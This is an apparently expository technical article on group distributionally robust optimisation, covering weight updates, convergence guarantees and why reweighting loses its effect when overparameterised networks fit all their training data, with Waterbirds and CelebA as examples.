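When a batch contains no examples from a group, the released code sets that group's loss to zero for the step, which multiplies its weight by exp(0) = 1. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then reduces that group's weight, because the other groups' weights have grown. A group that is often missing therefore loses weight relative to the others, however badly the model does on it.

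Sampling every group equally often largely prevents this. The sample commands that come with Sagawa and colleagues' code turn on equal sampling together with group DRO. Without equal sampling, a Waterbirds batch of 128 would contain 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches would contain none. Equal sampling raises the average to 32 and makes the chance of a batch with none negligible. With equal sampling from MultiNLI's six groups, about 1.7% of batches of 32 would still be missing at least one group.

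The batch version averages the loss within each group before applying the group weights, so combining these weights with equal sampling doesn't count small groups twice. Having more examples from a group makes its average more reliable but not larger. However, equal sampling shows the network each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times per epoch, which gives it many chances to memorise them.

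Not all software follows this procedure. The group DRO code in GOOD, a benchmark for models of graph data, leaves out groups missing from a batch and resets the weights to equal values for every batch, so changes in the weights don't accumulate. With a step size of 0.1, the value in the code's usage example, losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 would always give the nearly equal weights in the first row of the table. Results from code that resets the weights in this way aren't good evidence about Algorithm 1.

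Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, argue that the standard update is too noisy when batches cover few groups. Their setting is an extreme case, with three examples per batch and at least nine groups, and standard group DRO did worse there than ordinary fine-tuning on three of four language models. They also call the update "stateless" about long-term difficulty, which is only partly fair because the weights accumulate every past loss, though each new loss enters unsmoothed. Their alternative feeds smoothed losses into the update and replaces the usual entropy with one that lets weights reach exactly zero. It then converts the weights into multipliers between 1 and a fixed ceiling, so hard groups count for more but easy groups never count for less than in ordinary training. With these multipliers, the model no longer trains directly on the minimax objective.

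For the image networks, Sagawa and colleagues also used *momentum*, which combines recent gradients in each model update. Their setting of 0.9 averages over roughly the last ten steps, so changes in the group weights affect the model with a short delay. The group weights are updated without momentum.

Group DRO adds little computation to training. Each step already computes the loss and its gradient for a large network, and group DRO adds only a few averages and one exponential per group. Sagawa and colleagues report that run time differs by less than 5% for the same number of epochs. In their conference slides, they also report that group DRO takes about as many steps to converge as ERM.

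### Reading a log of the weights

The released code prints each group's weight, loss and accuracy during training. These numbers are worth checking because a bad step size doesn't necessarily cause an error or an obviously broken model.

Training typically starts with equal group weights, which then diverge. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) plots the weights for a related method with the same kind of update, and they rise gradually for the minority groups and fall for the majority groups. If the method is working, the losses of the groups with rising weights should fall, and the weights should then change more slowly.

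The log below shows oscillation in the two-group example from the previous section, where the right weight on B is 0.75 and both losses should end at 0.5625. The groups start with equal weights, and the model starts at t = 0.5, which minimises the weighted loss for those weights. The model's step size is 0.1 and the weights' step size is 10, which is far too high. Each step uses the exact group losses, so sampling noise causes none of the movement.

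| Step | Weight on B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.358 | 0.661 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.432 | 0.618 |
| 13 | 0.965 | 0.579 | 0.557 |
| 17 | 0.486 | 0.531 | 0.574 |
| 20 | 0.876 | 0.564 | 0.562 |

The adversary puts nearly all its weight on B and keeps it there after A has become the worse group, because B's accumulated loss is still higher. By the time the weight moves to A, the model has gone too far in favouring B. This problem shows up in training as repeated reversals in which group is worst, with the weights reversing later than the losses. The swings die out in this simple example, but sampling noise can keep them going in a real network.

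Reducing the weights' step size to 0.1 removes the oscillation, but the weight on B is then only 0.67 after 20 steps. When both step sizes are small, this example oscillates near its solution if η_q is more than 4/3 of η_θ. The threshold differs between problems, but the ratio of the two step sizes generally matters as well as their absolute values.

The other pattern to watch for is collapse, where one group's weight approaches 1 and stays there. Critical Data's *GroupDRO (Worst-Group Robustness)*, the documentation for a tool that uses group DRO to detect shortcuts, interprets this as a sign that the group is "systematically hard". The losses help to check this. If the group's loss stays high and flat while its weight approaches 1, as in the example with constant losses, the model may be unable to improve on that group, perhaps because its labels are noisy. In that case, a smaller step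 size would only delay the collapse. If the group's loss has fallen below another group's but its weight hasn't moved, the weight is still high because of the losses accumulated earlier in training.

Flat weights can be a sign of balanced performance, the explanation given in the same documentation, but a step size that is too small also gives flat weights, and so do training losses close to zero in every group.

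## What is proved about convergence, and for which models

In the two-group example, suitable step sizes bring the model and the group weights close to the minimax solution. Sagawa and colleagues proved a general guarantee of this kind for models with convex losses. Later papers reduced the number of training examples that such a guarantee needs. All these proofs rely on convexity, so they don't cover deep networks.

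### The original guarantee

Proposition 2 in Sagawa and colleagues' paper concerns Algorithm 1, which uses one example per step. It makes three assumptions:

- The loss on every example is convex in the parameters and lies between 0 and some number M.
- The loss is *Lipschitz*: moving the parameters by a distance d changes it by at most G × d.
- The allowed parameter vectors form a convex set and have a length of at most R.

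Logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the inputs, meets these conditions if its inputs and parameters are bounded. The guarantee is for the *average model*, whose parameters are the averages of the parameters over all T steps. Its error is the difference between its worst-group loss and the lowest possible worst-group loss. On average over the random draws,

**error ≤ 2m √(10(R²G² + M² log m)/T).**

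With four groups and R = G = M = 1, this bound reaches 0.1 after about 153,000 steps. The bound is proportional to 1/√T, so reaching 0.01 takes about 15.3 million steps.

The averaging matters because the model may never converge. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, and two groups have losses of (1 + θ)/2 and (1 − θ)/2. The minimax solution is θ = 0, where both losses are 0.5. If training starts from θ = 0.5 with equal weights, and uses the exact group losses and a step size of 0.5 for both updates, θ moves to −0.5 in 12 steps, returns to 0.5 in about as many, and keeps swinging for as long as training lasts. The worst-group loss is 0.75 at each end of the swing, but the average of θ approaches 0. The swings persist because these losses are linear and lack the curvature of the squared error, which damped the swings in the earlier example.

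### Where the factor m comes from

The proof applies a 2009 theorem by Nemirovski and colleagues about two-player games in which the loss is convex in one player's choice and linear in the other's, and each player has only noisy estimates of its gradients. The theorem bounds the error by 2√(10(R²A + B log m)/T), where A and B are limits on the average squared size of the noisy gradients for the model and the group weights, respectively. The log m is the relative entropy between equal weights and all the weight on one group, which is the furthest the group weights might have to move.

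The theorem requires the noisy gradients to equal the true ones on average. Algorithm 1 uses only the group it has drawn, so its gradients average 1/m of the true ones, where m is the number of groups, and the proof multiplies them by m. The estimate for the model is then m times the drawn group's weight times its gradient. For the group weights, if four groups all have a loss of 0.5, the estimate is 2 for the group drawn and 0 for the other three.

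Multiplying by m keeps the estimates correct on average but makes them much noisier. Sagawa and colleagues bound the squared sizes of the estimates by m²G² and m²M², which puts a factor of m in front of the square root in the convergence bound.

This bound is looser than necessary. For the model, the squared size of the estimate averages at most m²G² × (q₁² + … + q_m²)/m, which can't exceed mG² because the squared weights sum to at most 1. A similar bound holds for the group weights if each entry of the estimate counts in proportion to its group's weight. Algorithm 1 therefore probably slows down less as the number of groups grows than Proposition 2 suggests.

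### The error as a sum of two regrets

Soma and colleagues use a more flexible kind of proof, which treats the model and the adversary as two separate learners and measures each by its *regret*. The model's regret is its total weighted loss over the T steps, minus the total that the minimax model θ* would have had with the same weights. The adversary's regret is the total loss it could have had by keeping all the weight on the best single group, minus the total it did have. They then show that

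**error of the average model ≤ (model's regret + adversary's regret)/T.**

Since the losses are convex, the average model's loss on any group is at most the average of the successive models' losses on that group. The average model's worst-group loss is therefore at most the average weighted loss during training plus the adversary's regret divided by T. That average weighted loss equals the average weighted loss of θ* plus the model's regret divided by T. The weighted loss of θ* never exceeds its worst-group loss, which is the minimax value.

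Any two learning rules therefore solve the problem if their regrets grow more slowly than T, so researchers can keep ordinary gradient descent for the model and look for a better rule for the adversary.

### Drawing the group according to its weight

An adversary that sees one group's loss per step is in the same position as a gambler who has m slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. This is the *multi-armed bandit* problem, and EXP3 is a standard algorithm for it. Soma and colleagues built GDRO-EXP3 on it by changing two things in Algorithm 1:

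1. The algorithm draws group g with probability q_g instead of 1/m, and then takes an ordinary gradient step without the factor q_g.
2. It divides the observed loss by q_g before using it in the exponential update.

With the first change, groups with high weights are drawn more often instead of counting for more when they are drawn. The model's average step keeps the right direction, and the gradient is never larger than G, however many groups there are. The second change corrects for the unequal sampling. If a group has a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, its estimated loss is 5 in the 10% of steps that draw it and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5.

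The resulting bound is √(2(D²G² + 2M²m log m)/T), where D is the largest distance between two allowed parameter vectors. The number of groups, m, is now inside the square root and affects only the adversary's part of the error.

A second algorithm, GDRO-TINF, replaces the usual entropy with *Tsallis entropy*. The usual version adds a multiple of the estimated loss to log q_g. The Tsallis version subtracts a multiple of it from 1/√q_g, then searches numerically for the shift that makes the weights sum to 1. Low-loss groups then lose weight more slowly, so the algorithm keeps checking them. This removes the logarithm from the bound, which becomes √(2(D²G² + 4M²m)/T). Its constant is larger, so it is smaller than the first bound only when there are at least eight groups.

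### How many examples any algorithm needs

Soma and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their proof uses a model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each group's loss is the result of a coin toss (0 or 1) plus a term that is δ(1 − θ) in the first m − 1 groups and δθ in the last group. If all the coins are fair, the best choice is θ = 1/2. If one of the first m − 1 groups' coins lands on 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, the best choice is θ = 1.

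Every value of θ has an error of at least δ/4 in one of these two cases, so the algorithm must determine which case it is in. Telling a biased coin from a fair one takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses, and any of the m − 1 groups might have the biased coin. An algorithm that guarantees an error of ε therefore needs on the order of m/ε² examples. GDRO-EXP3's bound corresponds to (m log m)/ε² examples, which is higher only by a factor of log m. Proposition 2 corresponds to (m² log m)/ε².

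### A gap in the proofs and how the revision deals with it

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, pointed out a mistake in the original analysis of both new algorithms. That analysis used regret bounds that compare the adversary with a fixed set of weights chosen before training, but the final model's worst group depends on which examples the algorithm happened to draw.

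This difference can be large. Suppose training ends half the time with losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, and half the time with losses of 1 and 0. The expected loss on each group is 0.5, but the worst-group loss is always 1.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in a 2022 method by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao. The method drew one example from every group and reused those examples for m rounds. After two rounds, the model already depends on the reused examples, so its losses on them are no longer unbiased estimates of the group losses. Haghtalab and colleagues later changed their method.

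Soma and colleagues revised their paper in January 2025 and changed "Optimal" in its title to "Near-Optimal". They replaced GDRO-EXP3 with GDRO-EXP3P, which uses a bandit algorithm whose regret bound holds even when the losses depend on the adversary's earlier choices. The new algorithm adds a small bonus to every group's estimate and draws uniformly with a small probability. This repairs the guarantee on the worst-group loss, at least up to a constant factor.

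The revised guarantee for the Tsallis version is much weaker, because it compares the average model with θ* only under the fixed saddle-point weights q*. In the swinging example above, those weights are equal, so the weighted loss is 0.5 for every θ. Even θ = 1, which has a worst-group loss of 1, would satisfy the guarantee. A full repair may be impossible, because Audibert and Bubeck conjectured in 2010 that no bandit algorithm can avoid the logarithm when losses depend on its earlier choices.

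### One example per round, or one from every group

Zhang and colleagues proved guarantees for two algorithms. The first draws one example from every group in each round, so the adversary gets an estimate of every group's loss and nothing has to be multiplied by m. The second draws a single example, from a group chosen according to the weights. It divides by the weight plus a small constant, which keeps its estimates from becoming huge when the weight is tiny. The constant makes the estimates slightly biased but much less noisy.

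The table shows what each bound requires for four groups, G = M = 1, parameters in a ball of radius 1 (so D = 2), and an expected error of 0.1.

| Algorithm | Examples per round | Rounds | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | 153,000 | 153,000 |
| GDRO-EXP3P, Soma and colleagues | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One example from every group, Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
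| One example in total, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 33,000 | 33,000 |

The figure of 3,000 is less certain than the others because the revised theorem gives explicit constants, but its proof depends on a regret bound whose constant is left out. GDRO-EXP3P also may not learn 50 times as fast as Algorithm 1. Dropping the numerical constants from both formulas and measuring size by the radius in both gives a ratio of only about 6.

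Zhang and colleagues' two algorithms need about the same number of examples, but the first needs far fewer updates. The first is also closer to how people use group DRO, because they sample the groups equally and their batches usually contain every group. The factor m in Proposition 2 therefore matters little for such training.

All these numbers are upper limits and are probably loose. For instance, Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that holds with a chosen probability instead of on average. Using it to guarantee an error of 0.1 with 95% probability would raise their first algorithm's 7,500 rounds to about 446,000.

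### Whether faster rates show up in experiments

For convex losses, experiments agree with the theory. Soma and colleagues trained linear models on US census data from 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with six groups defined by race and gender. The errors of all three algorithms fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and both new algorithms converged faster than Algorithm 1. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew as the number of groups increased, as expected from the theory.

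They also trained deep networks on five datasets, some with more than one kind of regularisation, and compared worst-group performance in eight settings. GDRO-EXP3P beat the original algorithm in two of them, and the Tsallis version beat it in seven. On Waterbirds with standard training, for example, worst-group accuracy was 75.5% for the original, 70.6% for GDRO-EXP3P and 77.4% for the Tsallis version.

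So the algorithm with the stronger guarantee did worse on deep networks. The evidence is weak, since each result averages only three runs and many of the differences are within the variation between runs. The new algorithms also used a step size tuned for the original. Still, these results give little reason to choose an algorithm for a deep network by its convergence rate.

### Easier problems and irregular sampling

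The lower bound of m/ε² describes the hardest problems, in which many groups have almost the same loss. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied problems where only a few groups have higher losses than the rest. They call a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every allowed model, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses all exceed those of the remaining groups by at least λ. This set can differ between models.

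Their algorithm starts by drawing a set of examples from every group. At each step, it uses these to identify the groups with high losses, and the adversary then chooses only among those. Leaving out logarithms, the number of examples needed is of the order

**mn/λ² + (D²G² + β)/ε²,**

where n is the number of parameters. With 100 groups, β = 5, λ = 0.2, n = 10 and a target error of 0.01, the first term is 25,000 and the β part of the second is 50,000. The corresponding part of the general bound, m/ε², is 1,000,000.

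The first term makes this version useless for a network with millions of parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version whose bound doesn't depend on n, provided the target error is much smaller than λ.

Sparsity is also a demanding condition. If there are two groups and the worst one changes from B to A as the parameter increases, as in the earlier example, their losses are equal at some point. With no gap between the losses at that point, β has to be 2 and the method saves nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found in experiments that the condition held around the best model, but the definition requires more than that.

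Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, allow the number of examples to change from round to round. This can happen when training depends on the bandwidth of mobile devices, or on how many people are available to label data. If r_j is the number of examples in round j, the error after t rounds is of the order

**(1/t) √((m/r₁ + … + m/r_t) log m).**

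One example comes from a group drawn according to the weights, and any others come from groups chosen at random from the rest.

If r is constant, the total number of examples needed does not depend on r. An irregular supply is less efficient. With four groups, alternating between one and four examples per round gives an average m/r of 2.5, whereas a hypothetical steady supply of 2.5 examples per round would give 1.6. The irregular supply therefore increases the bound by 25% for the same number of examples.

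The user can also stop the algorithm at any time, whereas many earlier guarantees require step sizes based on the total number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues had already removed that requirement, but with an extra factor of log t in the error, which Bai and colleagues avoid.

### What is missing for deep networks

When the loss is not convex, averaging good models can produce a bad one. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself. Both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are perfect, but their average, a = b = 0, always outputs zero. In practice, people use the network from a single point in training. Sagawa and colleagues chose the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data for their main comparison, and Soma and colleagues also reported their best iterate. This choice is sensible, but Proposition 2 gives no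 guarantee for it, even when the loss is convex.

The network is also not guaranteed to reach the best possible parameters. Suppose, for example, that a single neuron outputs max(0, w) and the right answer is 1. The squared error is 1 for every negative w and falls to 0 at w = 1. If w starts at −1, the slope is zero and gradient descent never changes w, whatever weight the adversary gives the example.

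For a single neuron, a suitable algorithm can provably get the worst-group loss to within a constant factor of the best possible. This is weaker than the convex guarantees, in which the gap to the best possible loss shrinks towards zero. If the factor were 5 and the best possible loss were 0.1, the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.5 however long training continued. No comparable result covers networks like those used on Waterbirds.

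The last gap is that the bounds on the number of examples assume every draw is a fresh example from its group. Training for 153,000 steps would then require about 38,000 different examples per group, but Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues also analyse convex training with a limited number of examples per group, using an objective that multiplies each group's loss by its own factor. For a group with n_g examples, the excess loss is of the order (1/n_min + 1/√n_g) log m, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. For the 56 waterbirds on land, this is 0.21 times an unspecified constant, where losses range from 0 to 1.

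When an algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the guarantees apply only to the training loss. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) studies this setting and uses the fixed set to reduce the noise in the gradients. But minimising training loss faster would not help much with a network that can fit every training picture anyway.

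## Why the weights stop mattering once every training example is fitted

A loss can't be negative, so a network with zero loss on every training example has the lowest possible average loss. Its loss on each group is also zero, so it has the lowest possible worst-group loss, and its weighted loss is zero whatever the group weights are. The same network is therefore optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Wen, Yu and Greiner made this point about adversarial reweighting in 2014.

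An overparameterised network can usually reach zero or near-zero training loss in many ways. On Waterbirds, the group DRO objective has the same value for a network that recognises the birds as for one that relies on the background and memorises the exceptions. The data and the training procedure therefore determine which network training produces.

### Results with standard settings

Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2019 paper by training ResNet50, a standard image network, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and the language model BERT for 20 epochs on MultiNLI. They kept the usual mild safeguards against overfitting, such as a small penalty on large parameters for ResNet50. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ERM, then group DRO.

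| Dataset | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 97.4 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| CelebA | 99.9 / 100.0 | 94.8 / 94.7 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 / 99.0 | 82.5 / 82.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference. The networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so almost no training loss was left for the adversary to reweight. The failures on new examples come from differences between groups in the *generalisation gap*, which is a group's test loss minus its training loss. On CelebA, the ERM network's accuracy fell by about 5 points on average between training and test, but by about 59 points in its worst group. Group DRO doesn't respond to this gap because it sets the weights using only training losses.

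On Waterbirds, however, group DRO scored 17 points higher, although both networks fitted every training picture. The paper describes the overall result as no improvement and doesn't discuss this difference. The test set's sampling error in the worst group is only about 2 points, so an unlucky choice of test pictures can't explain the difference. Variation between training runs might explain some of it, since the paper gives only one figure for each method.

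The exception is compatible with the zero-loss argument, which shows only that the objective has the same value for every perfect fit. Two training procedures can still reach different perfect fits. To predict whether they will, we need to know their *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to reach a particular solution among the many that fit the data.

### Why repeating an example changes nothing

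Researchers understand implicit bias best for linear classifiers with two classes. The label y is 1 or −1, and the classifier's score θ·x is a weighted sum of the input's features. The *margin* of an example is y(θ·x), which is positive if the classifier gets the example right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

The data are *separable* if some θ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling such a θ doubles all the margins and lowers the loss, but it doesn't change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the direction of θ. Training therefore keeps making θ longer. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that under gradient descent the direction of θ approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, the linear classifier that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from its decision boundary.

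Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why weights don't affect this limit. Suppose each picture of a waterbird on land has a weight of 62 and every other picture a weight of 1. The weighted loss then equals the ordinary loss on a dataset with 62 copies of each picture of a waterbird on land. Each copy lies at the same point as the original, so the copies don't change the distance between any boundary and its nearest example. The max-margin classifier is therefore the same with or without them. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved the result for weights that are not whole numbers.

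The formula for the loss leads to the same conclusion. When the margin is large, the logistic loss is close to exp(−margin), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

**w exp(−margin) = exp(−(margin − log w)).**

A weight of 62 has the same effect as subtracting log 62, about 4.1, from the margin. This is a big change when the margins are around 5 and a negligible one when they are around 1,000. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the weights' fading influence to the exponential shape of the loss rather than to overparameterisation itself, and they show that weights keep their effect under a loss that falls more slowly.

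### How long the weights keep some effect

This result describes the limit of training forever, which can be far away. In a small case with one negative example at x = −1, one positive example at x = 1 and a score of ax + b, the max-margin boundary is at x = 0.

If the positive example now has a weight of 62, the exponential approximation to the loss has zero slope with respect to b when 62 exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−(a − b)), which gives b = (log 62)/2, or about 2.06. The boundary is at x = −b/a, so it moves back towards 0 as a grows. But the slope with respect to a shrinks in proportion to exp(−a), so each further increase of 1 in a takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The boundary is at −0.21 when a reaches 10 and at −0.10 when a reaches 20, but reaching 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

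Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, consider this slowness an important limitation of using the limit of training to explain what happens in practice, so they studied the early phase. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, the network learned all these distinctions more evenly, by about step 70.

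They also solved a simplified model of this process exactly, using squared error as the loss. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce this ratio to less than √2, however large R is. For R = 62, the ratio falls from 7.9 to about 1.3, but weighted and ordinary training end at the same solution.

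The model deals with rare classes rather than rare combinations of bird and background, but it suggests one explanation for the Waterbirds exception. If group DRO gave more influence to the 240 pictures with mismatched backgrounds from the start, the network may have learned more about the birds before it began to memorise, and some of that learning could have survived to the end of training. However, nothing similar survived on CelebA, which counts against this explanation. Training on CelebA took more steps (about 64,000, against 11,000 on Waterbirds), but each step was smaller because the learning rate was a tenth as high. The length of training therefore doesn't obviously explain the different results.

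In experiments with deep networks, Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that fixed weights influenced unregularised networks less as training went on. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises evidence from their work and others' that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so results about fixed weights don't automatically apply to it. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to any method that repeatedly updates the model on a weighted sum of the examples' losses, even if the weights change at every step. This class includes both ERM and group DRO.

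The argument is simplest for linear models with squared error. The gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of that example's input, and the weight changes only the size of the multiple. However the weights vary, training can only add multiples of the training inputs to the starting parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), exactly one parameter vector reachable this way fits every example.

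Suppose a linear model has three parameters and two training examples, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and a correct output of 1 for both. Every parameter vector of the form (1 − c, 1 − c, c) fits both examples perfectly. But if training starts at zero and adds only multiples of the two inputs, the third parameter always equals the sum of the first two. A perfect fit then requires c = 2(1 − c), so c = 2/3. If training fits both examples, it must end at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the weights on the examples affect only the path the parameters take to get there.

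Zhai and colleagues prove three main results of this kind, all for sufficiently small step sizes:

- For linear models with the squared error, training converges to the same perfect fit as ERM from the same starting point.
- For very wide, fully connected networks with the squared error, the difference between the weighted network's output and the ERM network's output on a new input becomes arbitrarily small as the width grows. The bound falls in proportion to one over the fourth root of the width, so making it ten times smaller takes a network 10,000 times as wide.
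- For linear models with the logistic loss, the direction of θ converges to the max-margin classifier.

The result for wide networks depends on the *fixed-feature regime*. In an extremely wide network, each parameter can stay so close to its starting value that the network behaves like a linear model with features set by the random starting parameters. Ordinary networks, however, learn new features during training, and the networks in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments started from features learned on other pictures.

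There is no matching theorem for wide networks trained with the logistic loss and no penalty. Their parameters grow without limit, so the linear approximation eventually breaks down. This case is the closest to the classifiers in the table above, so the paper's title is broader than its theorems. A penalty keeps the parameters finite, and the researchers show that the solution then stays close to the unweighted one unless the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

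Work on networks that learn features also suggests that the weights stop mattering. In *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Wang (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer that choose treatments for patients, with each patient's loss weighted by how well the patient did. As width and training time both go to infinity, the network approaches the function that separates the data with the smallest *variation norm*, a measure of the total strength of its neurons. This norm doesn't include the patients' weights, so they don't affect which solution is best, as long as they are positive. The result assumes that the network's predictions converge (apart from their scale), and it covers only fixed weights.

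All three of Zhai and colleagues' results for changing weights also assume that every example's weight settles at a positive limit. They did not prove this for group DRO, but they checked it on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. The group weights did settle, and ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The assumption is plausible for the squared error. The losses then typically shrink by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the accumulated losses that determine the group weights approach finite totals. The assumption is less plausible for the logistic loss, which on separable data falls only about as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the accumulated loss grows without limit. If one group's loss falls like 1/t and another's falls faster, the difference between their accumulated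 losses keeps growing, and the second group's weight shrinks towards zero. The classifier would then fit the second group with more than the minimum margin, so it might still approach the max-margin solution, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Why the solution tends to use the background

When the weights don't determine the final classifier, that classifier often isn't good for every group, and Sagawa and colleagues explained why in a 2020 paper. They studied fixed weights inversely proportional to group size because these are simpler to analyse than group DRO. Their theory therefore applies to group DRO only to the extent that group DRO reaches the same max-margin classifier.

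In their model, each example has three kinds of features. The first represents the bird and equals the label (1 or −1) plus some noise. The second represents the background and is 1 or −1 plus very little noise. The background matches the label in the majority groups and is its opposite in the minority groups. The remaining N features are pure noise.

When N is very large, the noise features of any two examples are nearly at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise features to θ then raises that example's margin and leaves the other margins almost unchanged. *Memorising* an example means changing θ in this way. It doesn't help the classifier with new examples, because their noise is different.

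The max-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so we can compare ways of fitting the data by the squared length of θ that each requires. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 50 of them in the minority groups. For simplicity, let the noise vectors have length 1 and be exactly at right angles to one another, so that raising one example's margin by s adds s² to the squared length. Let the bird feature's noise have variance 1 and the background feature have no noise.

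A classifier that uses the background with a coefficient of 1 gives all 950 majority examples a margin of 1, so it doesn't have to memorise any of them. The 50 minority examples have a margin of −1. Raising each one to a margin of 1 takes an increase of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the classifier's squared norm. With 1 more for the coefficient on the background, the total is 50 × 4 + 1 = 201.

The bird feature is noisy in every group, so a classifier that uses it leaves many examples, including majority ones, with a margin below 1 and has to partly memorise them. With the best coefficient, about 0.7, the amount of memorising averages about 0.46 per example and totals about 460, more than twice the total for a classifier that uses the background.

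Adding another 1,000 majority examples would not change the squared length the background classifier needs, but would add about 460 to what the bird classifier needs. Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. The squared length needed grows with the number of minority examples when the classifier uses the background, and with the total number of examples when it uses the bird. Using the background therefore takes a smaller squared length when the minority is small enough. If half the 1,000 examples were in the minority groups, fitting them without the bird feature would take a squared length of at least 1,000, and using the bird would take less.

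The group weights don't appear in this calculation. Every example needs a margin of at least 1, whether its weight is 1 or 62.

The max-margin classifier can combine the bird and the background, and the full proof allows for this. Theorem 1 in the paper states that its worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing, if:

- the majority groups contain at least 2,000 times as many examples as the minority groups;
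- the minority groups contain at least 100 examples;
- the noise in the bird feature has a variance of at least 1;
- the noise in the background feature has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100n)), where n is the number of majority examples;
- the squared length of the noise vectors is at most about n/600²;
- there are enough noise features.

For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features, which can't memorise anything. Weighted training gives this model a worst-group error below 1/4 with unlimited data, a bird-noise variance of 1, a noise-free background and the same 2,000 to 1 ratio.

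These conditions are extreme. They require at least 200,000 training examples and a background-noise variance below 0.004, and the ratio of majority to minority examples is about 100 times the 19 to 1 in Waterbirds. The theorem proves that memorisation can make a large model fail in this way, but its constants can't be used to predict how badly a network will do on a real dataset.

### What happens as models get larger

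The same paper tested the effect directly by training models of different sizes with weights that balanced the groups. On CelebA, the researchers used ResNet10, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and varied its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed the pictures through a fixed, pretrained network and then through 1 to 10,000 random projections, and trained only a logistic regression on the result. They also trained a logistic regression on random projections of artificial data. The table shows worst-group errors.

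| Data | Best small model, training | Best small model, test | Overparameterised models, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | low | 28.5% | about 55% |

In each case, the best model for the worst group was one that did not fit all the training examples. Average test error, by contrast, fell as models grew, so selecting on the average alone would have led to a larger model. With ERM, worst-group error was high at every size. Small size therefore helped only in combination with the weights, as expected if weights matter only while some training loss remains.

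CelebA is the more informative of the two image experiments because the whole network was trainable and could learn its own features. The error on CelebA was more than 60%, close to the 59% that both ERM and group DRO had in the 2019 experiments, even though the networks differed. However, neither of the two image experiments used group DRO, and a narrower network differs from a wide one in more than its capacity to memorise.

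The researchers used the artificial data to test the memorisation explanation more directly. The data had 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with 100 bird features and 100 background features. The noise in the bird features had 100 times the variance of the noise in the background features. When the researchers replaced the background features with uninformative noise, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error. When they made the groups equal in size, the overparameterised models did better on the worst group than any smaller model, which suggested subsampling as a remedy. Making the background features noisier also reduced the harm from overparameterisation, and smaller models kept their advantage only while the background was at least as informative as the bird. The memorisation explanation predicts all three effects.

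### A more recent theory for regression

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach a related conclusion without weights or separate groups. They study ERM with the squared error, where the model outputs a number instead of a class. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the main object in an input with an unrelated one, keep the background, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If the model ignores the background, this covariance is zero.

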